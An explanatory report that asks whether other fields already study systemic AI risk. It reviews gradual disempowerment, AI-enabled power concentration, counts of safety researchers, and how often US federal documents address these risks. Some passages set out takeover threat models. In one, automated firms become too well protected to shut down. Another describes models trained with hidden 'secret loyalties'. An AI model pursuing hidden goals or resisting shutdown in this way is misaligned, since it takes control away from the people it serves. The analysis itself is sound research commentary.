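# Do economics, political science and governance research already cover systemic AI risk?

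## The claim of neglect and the reply to it

AI safety is research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it is model-level work, in which researchers train a single AI model to behave as its developers intend, study its internals to find out how it reaches its answers, or test what it can do. For some years, some researchers have complained that this work misses the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, or when AI affects markets, states and societies, even if every system works as intended. A common reply is that other fields already study these dangers. Economists study automation, political scientists study arms races and the concentration of power, and policy institutes write about regulation. On this view, the dangers look neglected only to someone who ignores all of this work.

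Critch and Russell (2023) stated the complaint fairly precisely in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the risks that AI poses to whole societies. They argued that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risk (human extinction, or a loss from which humanity never recovers) had dealt with the misalignment of a single advanced system, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not want. They accepted that this is a real problem but rejected the assumption that harm on such a scale must start with it.

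### Will other people deal with it?

The two sides met in a short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, when Forethought, a new research group studying how to get through a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI, announced its launch there. A reader asked whether the group would work on plans to avoid gradual disempowerment, a hypothesised process in which humans lose control of the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their labour and judgement. A team member replied that the topic was in scope and that two colleagues were pretty worried about it, but that the respondent personally ranked it lower. The respondent thought people might well foresee the bad scenarios and stop them, especially with help from advanced AI. The likelier scenarios seemed more "alien" than bad, and where the outcome really was bad, the respondent saw no easy way to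 prevent it.

David Krueger, a co-author of the paper that developed the hypothesis, replied that many people were failing to see the problem coming, including the AI safety community, which he thought had been far too optimistic about companies putting safety ahead of competitiveness. He added that foresight would not be enough in any case, because these outcomes result from social dilemmas, where each party does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off. He then restated the opposing argument as he understood it, "if it is a real problem, other people will address it", and called it fallacious.

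That paraphrase is a little unfair. The Forethought reply was a forecast of how people would behave once the danger became apparent, not a claim that economists or governance researchers were already working on it. The two need different evidence, because reading existing work can test whether "other fields already do this" but can't test a forecast of future attention. The disagreement was also narrower than the tone suggests. Krueger thought the two sides might agree about how hard the problem is to steer, and Forethought's announcement described many areas outside alignment as particularly neglected.

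"Neglected" has a semi-technical meaning here. People who decide where to send money and talent often weigh a problem's importance, its tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and its neglectedness (how little effort it receives relative to its importance). The philosopher William MacAskill, one of Forethought's founders, guesses that AI safety gets roughly ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as a neighbouring problem, the use of AI by a few people to seize extreme power. But he was counting only the effective altruism and AI safety communities. Someone who thinks political science has spent a century studying how small groups take power will say that the guess leaves out most of the relevant work, and the ratio alone can't show whether that is true.

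### Three words for risks beyond the single model

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole society, economy or institution fails through the connections among its parts. The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase more narrowly, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. One of Critch and Russell's fictional stories illustrates the broader idea on a small scale. Employers screen job applicants with an algorithm that predicts who is likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past convicts cannot find work, and more of them turn to theft to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed because unemployment predicts property crime. Social media discussion of the arrests then feeds back into the predictions, making the same people even harder to employ. The algorithm may be quite accurate throughout, but the loop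 between hiring and policing causes damage that an engineer could easily miss by testing the algorithm alone.

Structural risk is risk that comes from how AI changes incentives and the balance of power, with no single accident or malicious act as its cause. The idea goes back to Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who in 2019 listed structure alongside accidents and misuse as a source of danger from AI. Critch and Russell cite them for the point that automated processes can harm a society when nobody in particular is primarily responsible. In a much smaller case, engineers disabled a self-driving car's emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car overly cautious and look worse than competitors' vehicles. When a forum post classified this as an accident, Krueger objected that he found it hard to imagine the engineers did not know the car would be less safe, though he allowed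 that they may have felt they had no choice with their livelihoods at stake. "Misuse" does not fit either, since nobody wanted a crash. Explaining the decision requires looking at the competition between the companies, and another team facing the same competition might well have done the same.

Multi-agent risk is risk from AI systems interacting with one another, whether they fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. The standard example is the 2010 "flash crash", in which stock-trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

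One event can fall under all three terms. The flash crash was a multi-agent failure inside a financial system, and competition for speed is a structural reason for firms to run trading programs. Each term draws attention to different causes, and so to different experts.

### Harm without a culprit

Critch and Russell modeled their taxonomy on the fault trees used in safety engineering, with branching questions that together cover every case. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Five of the six resulting types depend on what a technology's creators intended. In the type they list first, no single institution is primarily responsible for creating the problem. Their most ambitious story, the "production web", belongs to this type.

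The scenario begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that automate further close deals faster, and companies that insist on keeping human workers can't match their prices. At first, goods get cheaper, average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance. Meanwhile, a group of automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until the group can run without input from outside companies. Commercial pressure then no longer makes them look after human beings. Boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or merely placate them, and by the time the answer is clear, the facilities are too well protected, and too necessary for daily life, to switch off. Supplies of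 farmland, drinking water and breathable air begin to shrink.

Critch and Russell present this as a story, and it supports the claim that a disaster on this scale could happen without one rogue machine with a plan. A sceptic can fairly reply that the story still depends on misalignment, because the firms run on objectives that software picked up by imitating business leaders, and those objectives turn out to be bad for people. But every firm in the story buys a product that does roughly what it paid for, so a test of any one product would have raised little alarm. The more doubtful step is humanity's failure to agree on a shutdown in time. Critch and Russell defend it by precedent, noting that governments have found it hard to regulate the oil industry, which humans built and which has no advantage over them in speed of thought.

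### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, gives the fullest version of this kind of argument. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in what AI can do or on AI that schemes for power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures currently serve human beings fairly well. It calls this alignment, meaning only the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and does not claim that the result is complete or just. People maintain this alignment partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But the paper argues that it depends more on institutions being unable to run without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and labour's share of that output has stayed near 60% for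 over a century. Companies need customers who have wages, and a state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens represented. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. Calculators did arithmetic, for example, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work leaves people no such tasks to move into. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would adopt it even if nobody wanted the overall result. Competitors who hand decisions to AI will act faster. Copying an AI worker takes only computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions,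 which have few equivalents for software. And once families and firms expect a skill to lose its value, they stop investing in it, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

The parts also affect each other, which can make it harder for people to use the state to protect their economic position, or public opinion to hold the state to its duties. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and persuasion, and the policies they obtain raise their profits further. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from its citizens, while AI gives it new ways to shape what they believe. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

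Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through share ownership or a basic income, but lose their say in what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food in an economy that looks wealthy on paper. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, and they hold that the process could become irreversible and plausibly end in extinction. Past regimes that treated people abominably still needed them, and eventually collapsed if they could not support basic human needs, but a system that no longer needed people would not face that limit.

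The spending and labour figures show that institutions depend on people now, but not that they would abandon people once the dependence ended. There is some everyday evidence against that conclusion, since rich societies spend heavily on pensioners and severely disabled people, who do little paid work. The natural answer is that the economy still needs those people's relatives and fellow voters, and that this would change. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, raises a different objection. It argues that handing decisions over to AI systems could be a very good outcome if they are aligned, given how selfish and incompetent people can be, and that society may be able to deal with the problems as they emerge. Even the argument's proponents hold it somewhat tentatively. In an interview recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, another of the co-authors, told Robert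 Wiblin to think of kings who owned everything on paper and ended up as figureheads. Humans might likewise hold legal title to a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's while neither producing anything in it nor deciding anything about it. He doubted that their property rights would be secure, but he also said that it might be very cheap to keep humans alive and that the bad ending was not a foregone conclusion.

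Both sides of the dispute can cite the paper's sources. When Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may replace workers, they rely on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who described "worker-replacing technological change" in 2018. They also draw on the economist Nicholas Kaldor's old observation that labour's share of income stays steady. A good part of the paper's argument therefore comes from the fields that are said to ignore the problem. But the paper also notes that the existing debate often focuses on AI handing power to a small group of humans, and that power passing to the AI systems themselves deserves attention as well.

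### What the reply has to show

"Other fields already cover this" sounds like one claim, but it takes four premises to get from there to "so it is not neglected".

1. Other fields study these topics.
2. Their work should count as work on AI risk.
3. It explains the same mechanisms, and follows them to catastrophic scale.
4. There is enough of it.

The first claim is the easiest to accept in general, but it can be false for a particular risk. Economics, for example, has a long literature on machines and wages. It cannot have an equally long one on millions of AI agents bargaining with each other, because until recently there were no such agents to study.

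Even if the topic has a literature, whether that literature should count is partly a matter of definition, and people who agree on every fact may disagree about it. The forum post that Krueger criticised over the brake also made a distinction he liked, between AI risks with structural causes and "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes. A war that AI made more likely would belong to the second group. A scholar of deterrence may have useful things to say about such a war without ever having thought of her work as AI safety. She would be left out of an estimate of the AI safety field's size, but her results matter when judging where one more researcher would do the most good, to the extent that the people who face the decision can find and apply them. Forethought is closer to the AI safety field but raises the same difficulty, since it says that it focuses more than many organisations on issues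 beyond alignment.

The third premise can fail even when the first two hold. A field can study automation, and everyone can agree to count it, while its models cover no effects beyond unemployment. More subtly, an economist may assume that the state will tax the winners and compensate the losers, while a political scientist may assume that citizens keep enough economic power to influence the state. Each assumption is reasonable within its discipline, but each relies on the other. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the danger is that both assumptions fail together, and neither literature may describe that danger even if both are sound.

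Critch and Russell's comparison with food is useful for judging whether there is enough work. Small amounts of lead do damage that no one can notice in any single meal, and the harm to a society adds up slowly. Besides research on the subject, the United States has an agency that classifies and tests food and makes shops keep legible records. In 2023, Critch and Russell found no comparably pervasive and influential US body for algorithms. A correct account of a mechanism may exist in three articles that nobody uses. How much work is enough depends on how bad the outcome is, so the Forethought team member who expects something alien more than terrible can consistently ask for less than Krueger does.

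If one premise fails, that does not prove the critics right either. Existing work might leave out the catastrophic case because researchers considered it and found it far-fetched.

### Three tests of coverage

Discussions of whether a field "covers" a risk tend to confuse mentioning a subject with understanding it. Three tests separate the two. Work passes the topic test if it names the risk, or something close enough that a reader would recognise it. It passes the mechanism test if it explains how the harm comes about, through the same chain of causes that worries the critics. It passes the third test if it includes the catastrophic case, meaning very large or irreversible harm to civilisation as a whole.

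An imaginary labour ministry study estimates how many clerical jobs AI will eliminate in ten years and recommends retraining. As coverage of gradual disempowerment, it passes the topic test because it is about AI replacing human labour. It fails on mechanism because it covers the clerks' loss of income but not whether they also lose influence. The ministry could add a chapter on public finance, arguing that as income tax from workers shrinks and the treasury comes to depend on a few AI companies, ministers will have less reason to listen to former clerks. That would cover part of the mechanism, but not culture or any feedback from politics to the economy. The study would also lack the catastrophic case if the worst outcome in the new chapter were a decade of bad government that voters then correct. To pass, the ministry would have to consider whether the loss of influence could spread to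 nearly everyone and become permanent, though it could answer no, with reasons, and still pass.

The third test needs a stated threshold for "catastrophic" because writers define it differently. Kulveit and colleagues would count a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe even if everyone stayed comfortable. MacAskill estimates that if AI disempowers humanity, the species has perhaps an 80% or greater chance of surviving past 2100, and he expects that in most such scenarios people would feel fairly fine about their situation. If the ministry's economists took "catastrophic" to mean extinction, they could rule it out without considering the outcome that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

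## Who works on systemic AI risk, and whether governance work counts as safety

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, so anyone who wants a number has to list the organisations and guess how many staff each one has. Stephen McAleese did this in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents do technical work, such as testing models or studying their internals, and about 500 do non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy.

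It is doubtful that the 500 belong in the field, or that they work on the risks that critics call neglected. If both are true, the complaint that AI safety is too narrow is hard to defend.

### A count built from team pages

McAleese searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and then visited their websites. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and its staff's work, then made what he describes as an intuitive guess. At broad institutions, he also had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

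McAleese published two versions of his estimate. One gives 45 non-technical organisations with 489 staff, and the other gives 49 with 500, although the table underneath still adds up to 45 and 489. The total for active technical staff is 620 in one version and 604 in the other, and a reader noticed that he had listed Apart Research, a safety research group, twice. These discrepancies disappear when he rounds to 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. His guesses about each organisation matter more, and insiders corrected some upward and others downward. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where he had 30. But a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese had down for 25, thought perhaps a quarter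 of its work dealt with governing the most transformative kinds of AI, while the rest covered a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics.

McAleese's list is thinnest for universities and governments. University groups make up about 130 of the technical staff. Three public bodies add another 135 people across the two tables: 75 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the list includes no department of economics, political science or law, and no central bank or competition authority. These omissions greatly affect an estimate of how many people work on systemic risk, but hardly affect an estimate of how many study the internals of models. An economist who studies automation most likely works in an economics department, while most people who study model internals probably work at organizations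 on the list or closely connected to it.

"Non-technical" also covers more than governance. Of the 489 people in the table, McAleese counts 223 under governance, 161 under research and 79 under advocacy. Most of the rest work at Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress. As a rough check on growth, he counted the researchers tagged "AI governance" on Google Scholar, where academics choose their own subject tags, and found 45 in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. Some of that increase will come from researchers who adopted the tag without changing their research much.

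McAleese's growth rates are less reliable than his totals. He estimates that technical staff grew by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%, while non-technical staff and organisations both grew by roughly 30%. To calculate these rates, he assumed that every organisation had its present size from the year it was founded, so he counts 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. A reader who remembered 2015 objected that his estimate of about 50 people for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed.

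The growth rates are also hard to reconcile with his own headline figures. He counted 100 non-technical staff in 2022, and reaching 500 three years later would require growth of about 70% a year. Part of the rise probably comes from adding existing organisations that earlier counts had missed. Another reader noticed that each update had also raised the numbers for past years, and calculated that if this continued, the field in 2025 could be 50% to 100% larger than the count. McAleese replied that a change in his model explained some of the revisions.

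The count is now a year old. Another year of growth at his rates would bring it to roughly 730 technical and 650 non-technical staff, but that projection is unreliable because of how he estimated the rates.

### A few dozen people

*Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar (2025) wrote for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours and updated in December 2025, gives a much smaller number. It covers the danger that a tiny group of humans uses AI to take over all the important decisions about the future. Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" trying to reduce this risk, and fewer still doing so full time. As of September 2025 she knew of one public round of grants for it, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. She also says that lots of people in governments, the legal system, academia and civil society work on the concentration of power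 in general. Her article could therefore be quoted to support either the view that the subject is neglected or the view that it is crowded.

Gradual disempowerment has no comparable headcount. In its profile of the hypothesis, 80,000 Hours names four organisations where a person might do relevant research: Forethought, Rethink Priorities, the funder Coefficient Giving, and the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), which led the original paper by Kulveit and colleagues. McAleese's figures for those four, which list Coefficient Giving under its old name, Open Philanthropy, add up to 33 people. Most of them probably work on something else.

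McAleese's technical table also gives a small figure, 18 people. Eight in the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's group and three at a company called Softmax work on what McAleese labels multi-agent alignment. Two at Formation Research study lock-in, the risk that some state of the world becomes permanent, and five are at ACS. McAleese gives each group a single label, which hides some relevant work. For example, David Krueger's 15-person group appears under "RL safety" (the safety of systems that learn by trial and error), even though Krueger co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

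These figures give very different answers to the question of how much of AI safety covers systemic risk.

| Who counts as an AI safety worker | Who counts as covering systemic risk | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff only (600) | Technical groups on multi-agent alignment, lock-in or complex systems (18) | 3% |
| Technical and non-technical staff (1,100) | All non-technical staff (500) | 45% |
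| Technical and non-technical staff (1,100) | People whose main subject is AI-enabled power concentration (about 36) | 3% |

The 45% is an upper bound, because it counts people such as a campaigner at Pause AI and an official at the European AI Office as researchers on systemic risk, whatever their actual work. The 3% in the bottom row assumes that "a few dozen" means 36, but other readings change it only slightly, since 24 people would make 2% and 60 would make about 5%. A bigger weakness is that the 3% covers only one systemic risk. If three others had 36 people each, with no overlap, the total would be 144, or 13%. Some of these people may also be missing from McAleese's 1,100.

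Even the generous version of the narrow count is far below 45%. Evidence that ordinary governance staff routinely write about systemic risk could close the gap, but finding it would require examining what they produce, because their job categories don't show whether they write about it.

### Why not add every economist?

According to the reply to the critics, AI safety organisations are the wrong place to look. If that is right, perhaps the count should include political scientists, economists, sociologists and competition lawyers wherever they work.

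Counting everyone who works on markets, states or institutions produces a total that is useless for judging neglect. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that the world has about 10 million scientists. If just 1% of that number worked on these subjects, the total would be 100,000 people, and McAleese's entire field would be about 1% of them. Whether 36 or 360 people worked on AI-enabled power concentration would make no visible difference to that total.

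A count that reaches beyond AI safety organisations therefore needs a test of relevance, and any simple test will misclassify some people. Requiring that a person's work mention AI would include the economist who measures how many freelance writing jobs disappeared after the launch of ChatGPT, which may have nothing to do with whether people lose control of the economy. It would also exclude the political scientist who showed that governments funded by oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens, even though people who worry about gradual disempowerment rely on this kind of result.

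The oil scholar is also hard to count because he did his work decades ago. A headcount measures current effort, not the literature that past effort produced, and a field can have plenty of one and little of the other. Someone deciding whether to start work on systemic risk ought to know about both, but including him in this year's headcount would overstate current effort.

Probably the best way to do a headcount is by what people spend their time researching, whatever their department. Someone who studies how AI could make a society or its institutions fail would count, and an economist who spends a fifth of her week on that question would count as a fifth of a person. This would raise the figure above a few dozen without adding whole disciplines. The size of the increase is unknown because nobody has surveyed economics and politics departments.

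### Governance as safety work

People also disagree about whether the 500 belong in the field at all. The best argument for including them is that safety work should be judged by its results, and a safety technique prevents nothing if the companies that could use it don't. 80,000 Hours points out that the leading AI companies are in a race, and that they could use every chip they spend on safety research to make their models more capable instead. It concludes that reducing the danger takes people in policy and communications as well as engineers. By that standard, a civil servant who gets a testing requirement into law may do more for safety than the researcher who improved the test.

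Many things change the probability of harm. A diplomat who calms a dispute between two nuclear powers probably lowers the chance of a disaster involving AI, but few people would call her an AI safety worker. Governance work can also increase risk. Hadshar warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A person could spend a career on AI governance without anyone knowing whether it made the world safer, and the same is true of some technical research. Counting work by its purpose would help, because it would include the civil servant trying to reduce a particular harm from AI but exclude the diplomat.

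Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, want to widen the field much further. They think safety researchers concentrate on harmful content, misuse and existential risk, and pay too little attention to AI's effects on people's work over the medium and long term. They cite a study of online job markets in which adverts for writing and coding work fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and adverts for image-making fell by 17% after the arrival of image generators. They describe AI companies as "extractive institutions", a term from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for arrangements that concentrate wealth and power in a few hands.

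Hazra and colleagues argue that this counts as safety because the field claims to want AI that benefits people, and a person who has lost their livelihood and their say at work has not benefited. They also repeat the point from Kulveit and colleagues that replacing human labour could weaken people's influence over society. That is a reasonable argument about what "safety" ought to mean. But they recommend support for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains AI models, better detection of AI-generated content and wider participation in policy. Unions, labour ministries and copyright lawyers already deal with such things, and calling that work safety would not put more people on it. Most of the harms they list are also conventional, such as insecure careers, falling pay and students who learn less. The exception is the loss of influence over society, which they cover in only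 one sentence.

### Complementary but distinct

A more modest position accepts that systemic risks matter to AI safety but puts them in a separate category. In a March 2026 working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues call them sociopolitical risks, meaning threats to a society's ability to form shared judgements and act on them through institutions that answer to the public. They describe government as a loop in which citizens make demands, institutions turn those demands into decisions, and the results go back to citizens, who can object.

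One of their examples shows why they think testing models cannot be enough. An agency asks the public to comment on a proposed rule and checks identities, so no one can comment under a false name. Officials treat a long, well-argued comment as a rough sign that the writer cares about the issue and knows something about it. Then nearly everyone starts drafting comments with AI, and nearly every comment is long and well argued. The officials can no longer tell what the public wants, even though no one has cheated and no comment contains anything that a safety test would catch.

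Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept only part of the objection that better alignment would solve most of these problems. They agree, for instance, that models that flatter their users less would do less to harden people's opinions. But they argue that even a perfectly aligned model would make it easy to swamp an agency with comments, and would replace the workers whose cooperation gives citizens some power over the state.

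Their own sorting of the risks is less tidy than the word "distinct" suggests. They describe seven ways in which AI could damage institutions:

- Three persist however well researchers align the models. These are the overloaded agency, a flood of plausible content that takes far longer to check than to produce, and the concentration of power.
- Three come from the way developers currently align models. Training for safe and agreeable answers can narrow the range of opinions people meet or reinforce the opinions they already have, and it can carry a developer's values into the governments that buy its product.
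- One depends partly on technical defects. Officials and courts can't hold an AI system to account if its stated reasons do not match how it actually reached a decision.

Changing how developers train a model is model-level work. So in four of the seven cases, the damage appears in an institution, but engineers are responsible for part of the repair. The argument for a separate category is convincing for the other three.

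The case for counting governance work as safety is strongest where the remedy does not involve models. In 2024, Taiwan's government brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss deepfake advertisements that impersonated public figures. They favoured making platforms liable for the advertisements over policing content. A law followed, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. This before-and-after figure does not isolate the assembly's contribution, and fake advertisements are far from catastrophic. Still, a search for AI safety organisations would miss the people who ran the assembly.

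### Problems that outlast alignment

Another view puts systemic risks outside the technical framework altogether. 80,000 Hours argues for this by supposing that researchers have solved alignment completely and that everyone is confident AI will do as its users intend. A company or country with a lead could still use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Nations could still cover their land with data centres because a rival that did so first would end up with more AI workers. People would also have to decide how to treat digital minds, how to control newly invented weapons of mass destruction and who may claim resources in space. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse coined the phrase "grand challenges" for such problems.

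The thought experiment shows that technical alignment is not sufficient, but technical people can clearly still contribute to work on power concentration. Hadshar suggests training AI to obey the law, protecting models from tampering, and auditing them for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. The same audits could catch a model pursuing its own goals. Engineers who left power concentration to political scientists might neglect a defence that only engineers can build.

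The argument is stronger for gradual disempowerment, where an auditor might find no hidden defect. Even there, Kulveit and colleagues propose some technical work, such as AI delegates that represent people's interests while staying competitive with other systems. But somebody has to grant and enforce people's right to use such delegates in negotiations, which isn't an engineering problem.

### The objection from safety engineering

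Some specialists in accidents think the whole dispute starts from a mistake about what safety is. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, write from the tradition of systems safety, which engineers developed by studying disasters in aviation, nuclear power and industry. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases.) They keep the phrase "AI safety" but reject talk of risk "from AI", as if AI were a disaster in itself, and the habit of looking for safety inside a model.

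They hold that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. One of their examples is an algorithm that US healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra help. The developers used past spending on a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same condition, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had worried about bias, and the model predicted costs as they had asked. Testing the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have exposed the error, which lay in the choice of what to predict.

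Kroll and colleagues define an AI system to include data, software, procurement, incentives, management and politics. If that is right, governance is a necessary part of safety work. They regard alignment, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and better benchmarks as work on components, and think that some of this work is necessary but that it can't establish safety on its own.

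This argument is strong for hospitals and aircraft manufacturers, but it gets weaker as the system gets larger. A safety engineer defines the loss to prevent, then looks for a design that prevents it. An airline or a regulator can impose that design, but nobody can redesign the world economy, and competition between the people who run its parts is much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk from hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions distract from systems already in use. That would exclude most of the catastrophic cases before anyone had examined them. It also fits oddly with their account of past disasters, in which people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and failed to act, as with the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. Researchers who want people to act on warnings before the first accident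 have some reason to listen to warnings about machines that don't exist yet.

They endorse an earlier criticism that the community worried about existential risk has settled on a narrow set of technical solutions. That may be a fair description of research agendas, but it is hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of who works in the field, in which nearly half the staff do no technical work.

### Where the label matters

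Whether governance work counts as safety is partly a question of wording. Suppose two funders agree that a law requiring independent tests of AI models would reduce the chance of a disaster, but one calls the campaign for it safety work and the other calls it policy. If both have room for it in their budgets, they will make the same grant.

80,000 Hours says about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, citing McAleese's count of 1,100 people in AI safety. But 500 of those do non-technical work. On his figures, at most 600 people work on alignment and control, so a reader choosing a career would think the area about two-thirds more crowded than it is. The mistake comes from using a count of AI safety in the broad sense as if it covered only technical work.

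Between February and March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) made a small change to the wording of their paper that greatly changed what they were asking for. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, the February version, said that the field's focus on models and on loss of control "overlooks" sociopolitical risks, and that AI safety should move beyond tests of models "in favor of" tests of whole systems. It also assumed that the AI systems were already aligned. In the March working draft, they wanted tests of whole systems to complement tests of models, and described the two agendas as dependent on each other. The March draft also added authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, though according to a note, not every author endorses every claim. A laboratory that followed the February version would take staff off model testing, whereas it would need to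 hire to follow the March version.

Kroll and colleagues also want senior posts for safety staff, rewards for employees who raise awkward objections, and honest reviews after near misses. A company could do all of this without settling any question about existential risk. But a foundation that accepted their view of hypothetical inventions would stop funding a good deal of research on future systems, including much of the work on gradual disempowerment.

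No definition determines how many people would be enough, either. When a reader compared the safety field with the far larger number of people in green jobs, McAleese offered other comparisons, which he had produced with ChatGPT and a web search. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, for example, and the ITER fusion experiment has about 2,000 engineers and scientists. He took these as evidence that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. That may be right, but the genome project had a definite end point and its researchers could measure how close they were to it, whereas nobody can say what fraction of gradual disempowerment a research group has solved.

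A low headcount does not by itself mean that more people should work on a problem. 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but advises most people to bear it in mind for now rather than work on it directly. Publicising how a small group might seize power could prompt someone to try it, and a clumsy attempt at prevention could start a scramble for power. The advice exempts people who are well placed to help.

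On gradual disempowerment, the charity mostly wants research, and it thinks training in economics, history, philosophy, political science or sociology may be especially useful, alongside machine learning. These are largely the disciplines said to cover the subject already. If an economist switched to this topic, her old department would advertise for a replacement, while a group of 36 that she joined would grow by almost 3%.

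## What governance documents and risk taxonomies cover

Written work in AI governance is better evidence than a headcount, which can't show whether people in the field write about systemic risk. There is now far too much of this work for one person to read, so a joint project has used a language model to do most of the reading.

The project's two partners are the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues the harms people expect from AI, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET runs AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. The MIT catalogue sorts AI risks into 24 types drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. The project's first run scored over 950 documents against all 24 types, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) extended this to more than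 1,000.

### How the scoring works

To choose a model, CSET and the MIT group compared five of them with six human reviewers on six documents, and settled on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each risk, the model gives a document one of three scores:

- **None (1).** The document does not mention the risk.
- **Minimal (2).** The document mentions it briefly, in no more than a few sentences, and describes no specific measures against it.
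- **Good (3).** The document explicitly describes measures against the risk, with clear procedures, usually over at least a paragraph.

A document covers a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a bill that sets up an oversight board covers "governance failure" only if it also describes how such a board might fail.

A hypothetical bill on AI agents that buy electricity for public buildings would have minimal coverage of multi-agent risk if it only mentioned that agents from different suppliers might drive up one another's prices. Its coverage would be good if it also required an agency to test the agents together and to put human buyers back in charge when prices leave a set range. In either case, the bill would not have to explain why prices would rise or address the same failure across a whole economy.

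A minimal score therefore corresponds roughly to the topic test from the start of this report. A good score means that somebody proposed a remedy, which is different from passing the mechanism test. A long report that explained the mechanism perfectly but recommended nothing would not properly fit the definition of either score. Nothing in the scoring corresponds to the catastrophic case.

### What 684 federal documents mention

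*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used these scores to study one government in detail. It covered the 684 AGORA documents from US federal authorities with their last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table gives the paper's counts for ten of the 24 risks, and each count as a share of the 684 documents.

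| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage | Share of 684 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 1.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 2.3% |
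| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 5.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 6.0% |
| Unreliable or incapable AI | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 10.4% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 10.7% |

Only nine documents in six years mention the dangers of AI systems interacting, and only one proposes a remedy in any detail. The share of documents that mention these dangers is low partly because the archive includes very small items that would not be expected to discuss them. One of the 684, for example, is a section of a flood-monitoring act that sets up a research fellowship in hydrology. It is included because it names AI and machine learning as possible research topics. Such items lower the share for every risk in the same proportion, so it is fairer to compare the risks with one another than to judge a share on its own.

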